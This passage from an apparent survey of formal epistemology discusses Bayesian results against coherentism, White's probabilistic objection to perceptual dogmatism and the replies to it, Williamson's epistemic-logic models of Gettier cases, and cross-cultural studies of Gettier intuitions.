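With more suspects, two guessers are less likely to pick the same name, but Smith is also less likely to be guilty before anyone testifies. Which effect is stronger depends on how common truth-tellers are. Shogenji's ratio is 10 with ten suspects and 100 with a hundred, so in the bottom row greater coherence goes with a lower probability. A measure that ranked the cases the other way would fail in the top row. Olsson proved that every measure fails in this way unless it gives the same score to all cases in which two witnesses fully agree.

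The overlap measure does give them all the same score, but it can give more convincing evidence a lower score. If two people who watched a die roll both report that it landed on one, their overlap is perfect. If instead 99 people report a one and another reports "one or two", their evidence is far more convincing, but the overlap is only a half.

### What coherence is still good for

Huemer objects that Bovens and Hartmann's condition "other things being equal" should also require each claim in one story to have the same initial probability as the corresponding claim in the other, since those probabilities are not a matter of coherence. X and Y break this rule, because their claims have average initial probabilities of 28 and 42 per cent. But the rule does not remove the problem for stories with four claims. Suppose every claim has an initial probability of 37 per cent, and each story has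 a 10 per cent chance of being entirely true. The first story has a 54 per cent chance of containing exactly two false claims and a 36 per cent chance of containing four. The second has a 9 per cent chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 81 per cent chance of containing three. After reports from good witnesses, the first story is more probable than the second (95 per cent to 91), but after reports from poor witnesses it is less probable (39 per cent to 41).

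Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, also suggests that one could hold still more things equal, since different measures call for different conditions. But holding too much equal may leave no difference in coherence to compare. For example, if two stories have the same probability as a whole and their claims have the same individual probabilities, Shogenji's ratio is the same for both.

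Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Two people who independently accuse Smith provide the kind of agreement that coherentists value. One person who accuses him twice does not, even though the content is the same. This is a fair point about the theory of justification, but if coherence includes the independence of the sources, we can no longer tell how coherent a story is by examining the story alone.

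The theorems show that a more coherent story is not always more probable, but they leave open whether it usually is. Staffan Angere tested this with computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is more probable in most cases, though some measures do better than others. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) compares the measures as rules of thumb for people who have only part of the relevant information. The measures differ more in quality when people know more. Coherence is therefore a useful guide, but for someone who knows almost nothing about the sources, all the measures are about equally good, and the story's initial probability may work just as well.

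Agreement can also be evidence that the witnesses are reliable. In Olsson's model, if 10 per cent of witnesses are truth-tellers, then after two have named Smith, the chance that a given one of them is a truth-teller rises to 17 per cent with ten suspects and to 55 per cent with a hundred. In this model, a higher Shogenji ratio always means a higher chance that the witnesses are reliable, even when the accusation is less probable. Stefan Schubert, who developed this idea with Olsson, later proved that no measure of coherence has this property in general.

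In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) reject two popular requirements on measures of coherence, which they call Agreement and Dependence, and propose a measure that draws on the intuitions behind both.

Coherentists can also reply to the result about worthless witnesses. They hold that only other beliefs can justify a belief, but they can accept that a single report raises the probability of its content, provided it does so only because of what we already believe about the witnesses. They must then explain what supports those beliefs. Agreement among further reports cannot be the whole answer, because those reports would need some credibility too.

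BonJour began to move away from coherentism in 1989, eight years before Huemer's proof, and by 1999 he was defending foundationalism. One weakness was already visible in his 1985 book, which presumed that a person has a roughly correct idea of what she believes, because otherwise she could not tell whether her beliefs cohere. It is hard to see how a coherentist could justify this presumption, since any appeal to the coherence of a person's beliefs would already rely on it.

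## The red-looking table: can experience alone justify belief?

Foundationalism, the view BonJour eventually adopted, usually starts from beliefs about what one sees. These beliefs face a dilemma that goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Suppose a table looks red to a woman. If she needs a reason to trust her eyes in order to be justified in believing that it is red, that reason needs another to support it, and so on without end. If she needs no such reason, it is unclear why the table's looking red should justify her belief.

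### Dogmatism

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, takes the second option. On this view, which Pryor calls dogmatism, when the table looks red to the woman, that experience gives her some justification for believing that it is red. The justification is *immediate*, meaning it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. She does not first need reason to think that her eyes work or that the light is normal, and she does not have to reason from the premise that the table looks red to her. Michael Huemer, who proved the result about worthless witnesses, defended a similar view in 2001.

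Immediate justification can still be lost. If a friend tells the woman that the lamp is red, she should stop relying on the table's look until she has some other reason to think the table is red. Pryor's most extreme example is a ticker tape at the bottom of someone's visual field with the message that she is a brain in a vat. Unless something like this happens, she does not have to rule out being a brain in a vat.

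Dogmatism does not cover everything people learn by looking. A driver who sees the needle at "E" and thinks her tank is empty relies on what she knows about fuel gauges, even if she makes no conscious inference. Pryor leaves psychologists to settle how much experience itself represents, for instance whether people see a whole hand or only a flesh-coloured surface.

The view appealed to philosophers mainly as an answer to scepticism. Applied to the table, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

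1. The woman's experience can justify her in believing that the table is red only if she already has reason to believe that it is not a white table in red light.
2. Any reason she has for believing that must itself come from perception.
3. So her experience cannot justify her in believing that the table is red.

Some philosophers reject the second premise because they think that people may presume their senses to be reliable, or that orderly experiences like ours are unlikely to come from dreams or demons. Pryor finds these replies unconvincing and rejects the first premise instead. This will not persuade a sceptic, but Pryor only wants to show that the rest of us can resist the argument without giving up anything we find obvious about perception.

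Dogmatism also fits what people say. Someone asked why she thinks the table is red will say that she can see it, and will rarely add that her eyes are reliable. A small child can be justified in the same belief without being able to defend it.

However, the woman knows that a red table is not a white table in red light. If her experience justifies her in believing that the table is red, it also seems to justify her in believing that it is not a white table in red light. Pryor accepted this consequence in 2004. Critics such as Stewart Cohen thought this justification came too easily, since she would have ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting.

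### White's proof

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, states this suspicion in terms of probability. Let R be the proposition that the table is red, L that it looks red, and T ("the trick") that it is white but looks red because of a red light. Before the woman looks, her credence in the trick is above 0 and she is not certain that the table will look red.

1. The trick entails that the table looks red, so p(L | T) = 1.
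2. By Bayes' theorem, p(T | L) = p(T) / p(L). Since p(L) is below 1, this is greater than p(T).
3. So her credence that there is no trick should fall when she sees that the table looks red.
4. If the table is red, there is no trick. So her new credence that it is red cannot exceed her new credence that there is no trick.
5. So her new credence that the table is red must be lower than her *old* credence that there was no trick.

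Suppose that she starts with a credence of 0.30 in a red table and 0.01 in the trick, and that the table would not look red in any other case.

| Possibility | Before she looks | After the table looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red table | 0.30 | 0.968 |
| White table in red light | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Table that does not look red | 0.69 | 0 |

The experience makes both the trick and the red table about three times as probable as before, so the odds stay at 30 to 1 in favor of the red table. She was therefore already confident, before she looked, that the table was red rather than a trick.

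We can draw conclusions about justification from these numbers only with further assumptions. One is that an experience can give someone justification she previously lacked for believing a proposition only if it should raise her credence in that proposition. The experience lowers her credence that there is no trick from 0.99 to 0.968, so it cannot be what justifies her in dismissing the trick. Another assumption is the Lockean thesis. If full belief requires a credence of 0.95, she may believe that the table is red, but only because her credence that there was no trick was already above 0.95. Had she started with a credence of 0.10 in the trick, her credence that the table is red would have risen only to 0.75.

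The effect does not depend on tricks being rare. In *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, the table is as likely to be red as white, and white light is twice as likely as red. The table is sure to look red unless both it and the light are white. Seeing it look red therefore raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 3/4, but it also raises the probability of the trick, a white table under red light, from 1/6 to 1/4. The probability that the light is red rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

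White supports the proof with a thought experiment, which Moretti retells in *In defence of dogmatism*. While a man sleeps, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instruction. The first instruction is to replace his hands with perfect fakes, the second is to leave them alone, and the third is to cut them off and leave the stumps. The man knows the setup but not which card was drawn. When he wakes, his credence that he does not have fake hands should be 2/3. He then lifts an arm and sees what looks like a hand. This rules out the third card and favours neither of the others, so his credence should drop to 1/2.

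A dogmatist can point out that the man has ordinary evidence that his hands may be fake, so he could not have trusted his eyes anyway. But the case makes it hard to believe that looking at something could be a reason to think it is not a perfect imitation. Martin Smith's *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* gives an example without any such evidence. Someone fears that he is a brain in a vat, in a simulation where he seems to have a mole on his left thigh. He rolls up his trousers and finds a mole. Smith remarks that this would hardly relieve him.

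### Does the support have to come first?

Nicholas Silins accepted in 2007 that the woman's experience does not give her a reason to dismiss the trick, but he denied that her belief about the table must therefore rest on an independent reason to dismiss it. White's proof shows at most that she must *have* independent justification for dismissing the trick. Silins pointed out that whenever her experience justifies her belief about the table, she must also be justified in believing that she exists, yet nobody thinks the first belief rests on the second.

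Moretti objects that this leaves the inequality in step 5 unexplained. If her final credence in a red table can never be as high as her earlier credence that there was no trick, the natural explanation is that the former depends on the latter. I find this unpersuasive because the proof already explains the inequality. Her credence that there is no trick must be at least as high as her credence in a red table, because a red table entails that there is no trick. Her credence that there is no trick was even higher before she looked, because the trick predicted what she saw. Neither fact is about whether one credence depends on the other.

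But Silins's reply gives up much of what made dogmatism attractive. If the woman must have independent reason to dismiss the trick, the first premise of the sceptic's argument is true. She can escape the conclusion only by rejecting the second premise, which Pryor had hoped to leave alone. Silins rejects it, holding that anyone who has no reason to suspect a trick is justified by default in believing there isn't one.

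Wright (2007) explores a similar idea, which he calls entitlement, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*. Entitlement is a rational warrant for accepting the background assumptions that ordinary inquiry depends on, and it does not come from evidence. Wright and Silins disagree about whether the belief that the table is red rests on this warrant, but both need to explain how a person can be justified in an assumption about the world without evidence for it.

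The Bayesian model faces the same difficulty in explaining where the initial 0.99 comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the principle of indifference helps little. If a door may or may not be there, and may or may not appear to be there, and all four combinations are equally likely, seeing what looks like a door leaves the probability of a door at 1/2. Subjective Bayesians would allow the woman to start out either trusting her eyes or distrusting them completely.

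### Repairs to the formalism

Other dogmatists deny that the woman needs a rise in credence to gain a reason. Peter Kung's *On having no reason* (2010) uses the example of an unfamiliar card game. Suppose someone knows only that one of four players will win, and gives each a credence of 1/4 because she has no reason to favour any of them. She then learns the rules and works out that each player's chance is 1/4. Her credences have not changed, but she has gained a reason for them.

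The example shows that a credence can stay the same while the reasons for it improve. The table is a harder case, because her credence that there is no trick should fall, and a credence of 0.99 does not seem like the starting point of someone with no reason either way. Smith thinks that justification can sometimes improve even when probability falls. In the prison yard case, replacing the head count with the guard's identification would lower the probability of guilt by one percentage point, but on his account it would give the court a justification for convicting that it lacked before. He doubts that this helps the dogmatist, because the look of the table does not seem to replace a bare statistic with a better kind of evidence.

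Pryor and Brian Weatherson instead change how the model represents having no opinion. Under the usual axioms, someone who has never thought about red lamps must divide her whole confidence between there being a trick and there being none, so one credence can rise only if the other falls. Pryor allows the two credences to add to less than 1. A person with no opinion can then have a low credence in both, and an experience can raise both.

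Weatherson represents a person's opinions by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose the woman's set contains two, each of which gives a red table 0.30. One gives the trick 0.01 and the other gives it 0.30, so her credence that there is no trick ranges from 0.70 to 0.99. If she conditionalizes both functions when the table looks red, both ends of the range drop, to 0.50 and 0.968. But Weatherson also allows experience to remove functions from the set. If the look of the table removes the function that gave the trick 0.30, only 0.968 is left, so her lowest credence that there is no trick has risen from 0.70 to 0.968.

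This makes dogmatism consistent with a probabilistic theory of learning, but it does not explain why a red look should remove the suspicious function, which gave that look a higher probability than the other did. *Probability and Scepticism* (Weatherson 2014) gives a more general reason for departing from conditionalization. Many philosophers think we could not know without evidence that we are not brains in vats, since it is possible to be one. But conditionalizing on our evidence makes some such hypotheses more probable. So if we know from experience that they are false, conditionalization cannot be the only way to learn.

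Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, trace the problem to classical logic, whose law of excluded middle counts every statement of the form "P or not P" as a logical truth. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians and philosophers prefer, does not, so a theory of probability built on it can leave some probability assigned to neither P nor not P. Smith gives an example in which the trick has probability 1/3, its negation has 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 belongs to neither. Learning how things look rules out the last third, and the probabilities of the trick and its negation both rise to 1/2. Jehle and Weatherson prove that this is possible even for a person who doesn't accept intuitionistic logic, as long as they have any doubt about whether classical logic is correct.

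Smith's reply is that someone can doubt a law of logic without doubting its instances. A person who suspects that "either I'm wearing socks or I'm not" is not true by logic alone may still be sure that it is true. In the case of the mole, he proves that the dogmatist's repair has three consequences:

- The man must doubt that he either is or is not a brain in a vat with the appearance of a mole.
- Seeing the mole must make this doubt smaller.
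- He must also doubt that he either does or does not seem to see a mole.

The same consequences follow if the worry is that someone has glued a plastic mole to his thigh, which he could easily check. So the problem remains even if there is no fact of the matter about brains in vats, on the grounds that nobody could check. I think this defeats the intuitionistic repair, though not the others.

### What does she learn by looking?

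White's proof assumes that when the woman looks at the table, she learns that it *looks* red. Moretti thinks this misdescribes dogmatism. Her belief that the table looks red supports the hypothesis of a trick, because the trick would make the table look red. But the experience itself presents the table as being red, which is incompatible with the trick, so a dogmatist can hold that the experience counts against it. Conditionalization concerns only the effects of beliefs, so it doesn't cover the effect of the experience itself.

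White argued that the right response to an experience should not depend on whether one also notices how things appear. Moretti accepts that once the woman comes to believe that the table looks red to her, her justification for dismissing the trick should decrease. It follows, oddly, that she may have more justification for dismissing the trick if she pays no attention to her own experience.

In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller objects that no Bayesian model conditionalizes on experiences, so if White's mistake were failing to do so, dogmatism really would conflict with Bayesianism. In Miller's view, White's mistake is to update on the wrong proposition. Conditionalization describes how a change in one credence should affect the others, but not which credence an experience should change first. Dogmatists think the experience directly justifies believing that the table is red, so they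 should let it raise that credence directly.

If the woman became certain that the table was red, she could never lose that certainty by conditionalizing on later evidence, even if she found a red lamp. Miller therefore uses a rule of Richard Jeffrey's, which allows an experience to change a credence to a value below 1. Suppose the look of the table raises her credence that it is red from 0.30 to 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is divided among the other possibilities in their old ratio of 1 to 69, so her credence in the trick falls from 0.01 to about 0.0007.

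White replies that she also learns that the table looks red. Only the red table and the trick are then left, so her credence in the trick rises to the remaining 0.05, five times what it was originally. But the formalism doesn't require her credence in a red table to stop at 0.95. If the experience raises it to 0.995, her credence in the trick falls to 0.005. Her earlier credence in the trick then no longer limits her later credence in a red table, so step 5 of White's proof fails.

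The drawback is that the model no longer determines how much an experience should count. It would allow the same 0.995 for someone who had thought the trick as likely as a red table. Miller replies that earlier opinions can still affect how one responds to an experience, but that the model doesn't cover this effect. David Christensen complained in 1992 that an approach like this leaves too much unexplained.

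An informal objection concerns the same point. Tucker's *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* describes Wishful Willy, whose desire for gold makes a yellow object look to him like a gold nugget. Dogmatism appears to imply that his wish could give him a reason to believe he has found gold, which seems wrong. Tucker defends dogmatism by arguing that rival theories face the same problem. Vahid's *Dogmatism and perceptual justification* (2023) proposes a "reason-theoretic foundation" for dogmatism.

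### When a proof meets a plausible theory

The proof shows that several claims conflict, but not whether the theory or the formalism should change, since one can keep any of the claims by giving up another. G. E. Moore made a similar point about scepticism when he said he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic might use to show that he didn't know it. Weatherson likewise gives up conditionalization because he thinks we can learn from experience that we are not brains in vats, while White keeps the formalism and gives up the theory.

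It helps to ask whether the proof's conclusion is plausible without the mathematics. Smith thinks the "Bayesian objection" has the wrong name, because people who have never heard of Bayes' theorem can see that finding a mole is no reassurance. If he is right, changing the theory of probability would not answer the objection, since a good replacement should lead to the same conclusion. The proofs against coherence were different, because the idea that agreement makes worthless witnesses credible had seemed attractive until someone did the calculation.

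It also matters whether a change to the formalism has a use elsewhere. Jeffrey's rule clearly does, because Jeffrey designed it for any experience that shifts a person's opinions without making her certain of anything, and its advantages have nothing to do with scepticism. Sets of probability functions do too, since a single number describes ignorance poorly. But Weatherson's extra rule for removing functions from a set needs more support than the fact that it rescues dogmatism.

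Finally, a proof may refute only part of a theory. White's argument is strong against the claim that looking at a table gives a person a new reason to think the light is normal. It is much weaker against the claim that her belief about the table does not rest on a prior belief about the light, because a formula relating credences does not represent which belief supports which. A dogmatist could therefore drop the first claim and keep the second, but would need another answer to the sceptic.

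Moretti suggests that the woman might reasonably give the trick a low credence from the start because it is a worse explanation than a red table, for instance because it is more complicated. Whether Bayesians can set initial credences this way is controversial, but if they can, they have a reply to the sceptic that does not depend on dogmatism.

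## Gettier cases inside a logic of knowledge

White's proof is about how confident the woman should be that the table is red. It does not settle whether she *knows* it is, because a credence does not distinguish knowledge from a lucky true belief. Formal epistemologists who want to study knowledge mostly use epistemic logic, which Hintikka founded in 1962. In 2013 Timothy Williamson used it to argue, without telling a story like Gettier's, that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

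### Open possibilities

A model in epistemic logic begins with a set of possible worlds, which are different ways things could be. For each world, the modeller specifies which worlds are *open* to the person there, meaning that for all she knows she is in one of them. She knows a proposition if it is true in every open world. For the card player who sees only that her opponent's card is red, the open worlds are those in which it is a heart or a diamond. (On this definition people also know everything that follows from what they know, which is an idealization with problems of its own.)

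The modeller must then decide which rules the relation "open" should obey. Each world must be open from itself, because nobody can know something false. Few philosophers accept symmetry, the rule that if one world is open from another, the second is also open from the first. A brain in a vat cannot rule out that it is an ordinary person, so under symmetry ordinary people could not rule out being brains in vats.

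Transitivity is more controversial. It means that any world open from an open world is itself open, and it is equivalent to the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. Hintikka accepted this principle, but Williamson argued against it in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a jar of jellybeans.

Someone who looks at the jar can see that it contains at least 100 beans, but she cannot distinguish neighbouring numbers by eye. So for large numbers, she knows that there are at least *n* beans only if there are at least *n* + 1, because otherwise she could too easily have been wrong. Suppose that she knows this about herself and that the KK principle is true. She knows that there are at least 100 beans, so she knows that she knows it. Given what she knows about her eyesight, it follows that there are at least 101, so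 she knows that too. By repeating the argument, she could come to know that the jar contains at least any number of beans, however large. Williamson avoids this absurd result by rejecting the KK principle.

### A thermometer that is slightly wrong

The models in Williamson (2013), in *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic*, distinguish appearance from reality. Suppose that a woman reads a good but imperfect thermometer. A world is a pair (e, f), in which e is the real temperature and f is the apparent one, here the reading. She can see the reading, so every world open to her has the same f. If the reading is exactly right, she knows the temperature to within some margin c. If it is wrong, she knows less, and the range of temperatures open to her widens by the size of the error. In symbols, (e*, f) is open from (e, f) exactly when

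|e* − f| ≤ |e − f| + c.

Suppose the margin is 2 degrees and the reading is 20. If the real temperature is 20, she knows it is between 18 and 22. If the real temperature is 21, the reading is off by 1 degree, so she knows only that the temperature is within 3 degrees of the reading, between 17 and 23.

Her beliefs depend only on the reading, since she cannot tell how large the error is. Williamson assumes that she believes whatever she would know if the reading were exactly right. So when the thermometer shows 20, she believes that the temperature is between 18 and 22. This belief seems reasonable for someone with a good thermometer and no sign that anything is wrong with it.

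If the real temperature is 21, this belief is justified and true, but she does not know it, because for all she knows the temperature is 17.5. Unlike Gettier's Smith, she has not inferred anything from a false belief, so her case is more like that of Goldman's driver, who happened to look at the one real barn among the fakes.

The model also contains cases like Gettier's own. Suppose the thermometer shows 20 but the real temperature is 25. She falsely believes that the temperature is between 18 and 22, so she is committed to believing that it is either between 18 and 22 or exactly 25. This disjunction is true, like Gettier's "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona", but she doesn't know it, because she knows only that the temperature is between 13 and 27.

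The argument does not depend on these numbers. Take a case in which the appearance is accurate, and let P be the strongest proposition that the person knows there. Then take a second case that she cannot rule out from the first, in which she has the same beliefs for the same reasons but knows less. P is true in the second case, since whatever she knows in the first case is true in every case she cannot rule out from there. She still justifiably believes P but does not know it. Anyone who rejects the argument must deny either that she is equally justified in the second case or that she knows less there. *Inquiry* published Williamson's paper with replies from Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña, Jeremy Goodman, Jennifer Nagel and Brian Weatherson, and the exchange centred on these points.

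### Justification or excuse?

Williamson denies that the woman's belief is justified in the fullest sense, because he thinks this requires knowledge. He allows that it is justified in a weaker sense, closer to having an excuse. He compares her to a careful surgeon who kills a patient because an aggrieved technician has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has an excellent excuse, but his action is not justified.

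Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, object that neither sense of "justified" makes Gettier's question interesting. If a belief is justified only when it is knowledge, then justified true belief is trivially knowledge. If a belief is also justified when a person mistakenly thinks she knows, then justified true belief is trivially not always knowledge, since everyone agrees that people sometimes think they know things that they don't.

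They also question the account of excuses. A second surgeon who carelessly takes the nearest bottle also thinks he is doing the right thing, but he has no excuse. The first surgeon has one because it was rational for him to believe he had the right drug. So the explanation of his excuse already relies on rational belief, a kind of justification stronger than an excuse and weaker than knowledge. Most people have this kind in mind when they discuss Gettier, and the woman with the thermometer seems to have it.

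Williamson replied that a person's evidence consists only of truths, and truths never entail a falsehood. He concluded that a false belief never has the full support of the evidence, and that Cohen and Comesaña had not shown that rationality ever requires a belief with less than full support. In a second paper, *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, Cohen and Comesaña (2013) answer with an example. Someone seems to see a red table, has no evidence of a trick and hears everyone around her say they see it too. If she still does not believe that there is a red table, she is irrational, even if there is no table. They also quote earlier passages in which Williamson described people who rationally believe falsehoods.

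The dispute matters more for Williamson's theory of justification than for the argument against the definition. Defenders of the definition must allow for justified false beliefs, because otherwise the truth requirement would be redundant. Once they do, it is hard to deny that the woman is justified in trusting a good thermometer to within 2 degrees. Weatherson makes this an explicit premise in *Margins and Errors*. He is not sure whether Williamson accepts it or only thinks that his opponents should.

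### Does a small error cost her knowledge?

Cohen and Comesaña agree that Gettier was right and that logic can show it, but they reject the rule that any error in a reading reduces knowledge. They center the margin of error on the reading itself. If a thermometer shows 20 and the margin is 2 degrees, someone reading it knows only that the temperature is between 18 and 22, and she knows just as much if it is really 21. She knows less only when the real temperature is outside that range, and then the range widens just enough to include it.

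| Reading 20, margin 2 | She believes | She knows (Williamson) | She knows (Cohen and Comesaña) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really 20 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| Really 21 | 18 to 22 | 17 to 23 | 18 to 22 |
| Really 22 | 18 to 22 | 16 to 24 | 18 to 22 |
| Really 25 | 18 to 22 | 13 to 27 | 18 to 25 |

On their rule, there is no Gettier case at 21 or 22. There is still one at 25, because the temperature could be 24 for all the woman knows, so she does not know that it is either between 18 and 22 or exactly 25. The relation "open" is also transitive, so the KK principle holds. The jellybean argument does not apply, because it assumes a margin around the true number, whereas here the margin is around the apparent one.

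Cohen and Comesaña support their rule with an everyday example. A man steps outside, where it feels like 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and tells a friend that it is at least 65. The friend then checks an accurate thermometer, which reads 69. If the man's margin is 5 degrees, Williamson's rule implies that he did not know it was at least 65, because for all he knew it could have been 64. This seems too harsh, since the thermometer reading confirms what he said.

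Cohen and Comesaña also object that Williamson's model lets people know propositions that would be very strange to say. When the thermometer is exactly right, the woman in the model knows that the temperature is between 18 and 22, but she neither knows nor believes that she knows it. So she can know the proposition "it is between 18 and 22, and I do not believe that I know this". This resembles "it is raining and I do not know that it is raining", which nobody can know, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Williamson agrees that the strange sentences sound bad but denies that this makes them unknowable. It also sounds bad if an officer orders someone to stand to attention and adds that he doesn't think he is entitled to give the order, even if he is entitled to give it. They reply that the two cases are not parallel, since speakers who have no opinion about what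 entitles them to assert things still find the strange sentences odd.

Williamson objects to the rival rule mainly because it allows what he calls "cliff-edge knowledge". Under that rule, if the reading is 20 and the real temperature is 22, the woman knows that the temperature is not even a hundredth of a degree above 22. People who estimate by eye or touch do not seem to have such precise knowledge. Williamson also cites Goodman's point that a margin for error is supposed to keep a belief safe, and a belief that would be false if the temperature were slightly higher does not look safe.

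Weatherson argues for the same conclusion. An object weighs 830 grams, and a scale that its user may trust to within 10 grams reads 832. The user justifiably and truly believes that the object weighs between 822 and 842 grams. If the scale had read exactly 830, she would have known only that the weight was between 820 and 840, and could not have ruled out 821. Weatherson's principle is that nobody can learn anything from an inaccurate measurement that she could not have learned from a perfectly accurate one. So she cannot rule out 821 from a reading of 832 either, and her belief is not knowledge.

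Opinion polls seem to break this principle. Suppose 26 per cent of a population have some trait, but 28 per cent of a sound random sample of 500 people have it. With a margin of 4 points, the pollster seems to know that the figure for the population is at least 24 per cent. She couldn't have known this if the sample had matched the population exactly. Weatherson replies that the poll perfectly measured the people in the sample. A slight error in a scale is a reason to adjust it, but a slight difference between sample and population is no reason to change the polling method. Even if this reply fails, he thinks safety considerations are enough to produce some Gettier cases. If the scale is off by 9.5 grams, it could easily have been off by 10.5, and then the belief would have been false.

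Cohen and Comesaña describe an instrument to which the principle does not apply. It displays only a range, such as 58 to 62 degrees, which it does not calculate from a more exact estimate. The temperature is always within the range, and no part of the range is more likely than another. If the display shows 58 to 62 and the real temperature is 58, a display of 56 to 60 would not have been more accurate. It seems right that someone who reads 58 to 62 on the display knows that the temperature is not 57. But they admit that human senses probably do not usually work like this, because when it feels like between 60 and 70 degrees, 65 is usually more likely than 60.

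They also point out that Williamson's rule has a strange consequence of its own. When the thermometer shows 20 and the temperature is exactly 20, the woman knows that it is not 17.95. If the temperature were 20.1 and the reading the same, she would no longer know this, although 17.95 would be even further from the truth. Any model must allow either cliff-edge knowledge or this kind of fragility. The fragility seems easier to accept for ordinary thermometers and scales, where a larger error is a sign that the instrument is working less well.

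Weatherson's scale case also counts against several definitions of knowledge proposed since Gettier. Ernest Sosa, for example, holds that knowledge is a belief that is true because it manifests the believer's competence. Suppose the reading is 839, so the careful user believes that the object weighs between 829 and 849 grams. Someone less competent might have trusted the scale to within 5 grams and been wrong. The careful user's competence therefore seems to explain why her belief is true, yet the weight is so close to the edge of the range that she hardly seems to know. Definitions like Sosa's deal quite well with Gettier's stories, in which good luck cancels out bad luck, but this case involves only a small error.

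### Does the model assume its conclusion?

Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, asks why anyone should accept the two constraints on which the result depends. The first, which she calls Modesty, is that a person does not know the exact value even if the appearance matches reality exactly. The second, Distance, is that the person knows less as the gap between appearance and reality grows. Nagel thinks Williamson's reasons for the constraints are mostly restatements of them.

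He does argue that knowledge must vary between some worlds with the same appearance. If a reading of 20 could accompany any real temperature, and what the woman knew depended only on the reading, then she could know nothing about the temperature, because whatever she believed about it would be false in some world with that reading. The result would be scepticism about thermometers. But suppose that a man's sense of temperature is never wrong by more than 5 degrees, and that he knows this. Whenever it feels like 15 degrees, he believes that it is between 10 and 20, and he is always right. Nagel argues that he knows it is in that range even if the real temperature is 10. At 9.9 degrees his belief would be false, but then it would not have felt like 15, so he was never in danger of forming a false belief, and neither scepticism nor Distance applies to him.

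Nagel concludes that Williamson's Gettier cases arise for people who know that appearances can be slightly wrong but do not know exactly how wrong. She thinks most of us are in that position. People are less confident about a faint or brief sensation because it is harder to process, and this gives them some sense of how far to trust it. But this cue is unreliable. A driver among fake barns can see one perfectly clearly and have no hint that she ought to look more closely. On this reading, the model does rest on an assumption about human beings, but the assumption is plausible and is stated without reference to Gettier cases.

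Later work gives some independent support to the idea that margins widen. In an older type of model, the person always knows the value to within a fixed margin of the true one. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, show that this has an implausible consequence. Suppose a clock has 60 positions and one hand, which is at 20, and an observer's margin is 5 positions. For all she knows, the hand is at 15, in which case she could rule out everything above 20, or at 25, in which case she could rule out everything below 20. So 20 is the only position that she knows she can't rule out. But someone who sees a distant clock can surely know that she can't rule out 19 and can't rule out 20. If the range widens as the hand gets further from where it seems to be, she can know both. This favours Williamson's rule over fixed margins, but not over Cohen and Comesaña's rule, since on their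 rule the range also never shrinks below what the appearance allows.

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, offer an explanation of why knowledge shrinks as the error grows. On their account, some errors are less normal than others, and a person knows that she is not in a situation sufficiently less normal than her actual one. Suppose a situation is sufficiently less normal when its error is more than 2 degrees larger than the actual error. When the thermometer is exactly right, the woman can rule out errors above 2 degrees, and when it is off by 1 degree, she can rule out errors above 3. If she can rule out nothing else, this is Williamson's rule. The account does not mention justification or luck, so it is not just a redescription of Gettier cases. Its weak point is the choice of what counts as sufficiently less normal, since other choices produce other models.

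### Do people share the verdict?

Gettier's argument depends on the verdict that Smith does not know. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich questioned whether everyone would agree. They told American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore thinks that Jill drives an American car. He does not know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students were asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

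| Students' background | Participants | "Really knows" | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% | 74% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% | 39% |

Weinberg and his colleagues concluded that philosophers who consult their own verdicts may be studying the habits of their own culture. A verdict is poor evidence about knowledge if it depends on where a person grew up, which has nothing to do with whether Bob knows. This argument became the main experimental challenge to the method of cases. However, the experimental result rested on 46 students in the two non-Western groups, and later studies did not support it. Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar reported in 2013 that people's verdicts on a wide range of Gettier cases did not vary with ethnicity or gender. In 2015 Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the original experiment and found no cultural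 difference, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to reproduce the original result.

Edouard Machery and colleagues then tested whether people in other countries shared this judgment. In 2017 they reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all denied knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. A second study covered 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. Braeden Hall, Kathleen Schmidt and colleagues published the largest recent test in 2024, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge to someone in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a matching Gettier case. The judgment that Gettier relied on is therefore widespread but far from unanimous, and its strength varied between the three stories in the study.

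How researchers ask the question also matters. When a participant said that a character knew something, Nagel and her colleagues went on to ask whether the character knew it or only felt as if she did. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that most initial answers granted knowledge, and that the follow-up question pushed participants towards denying it.

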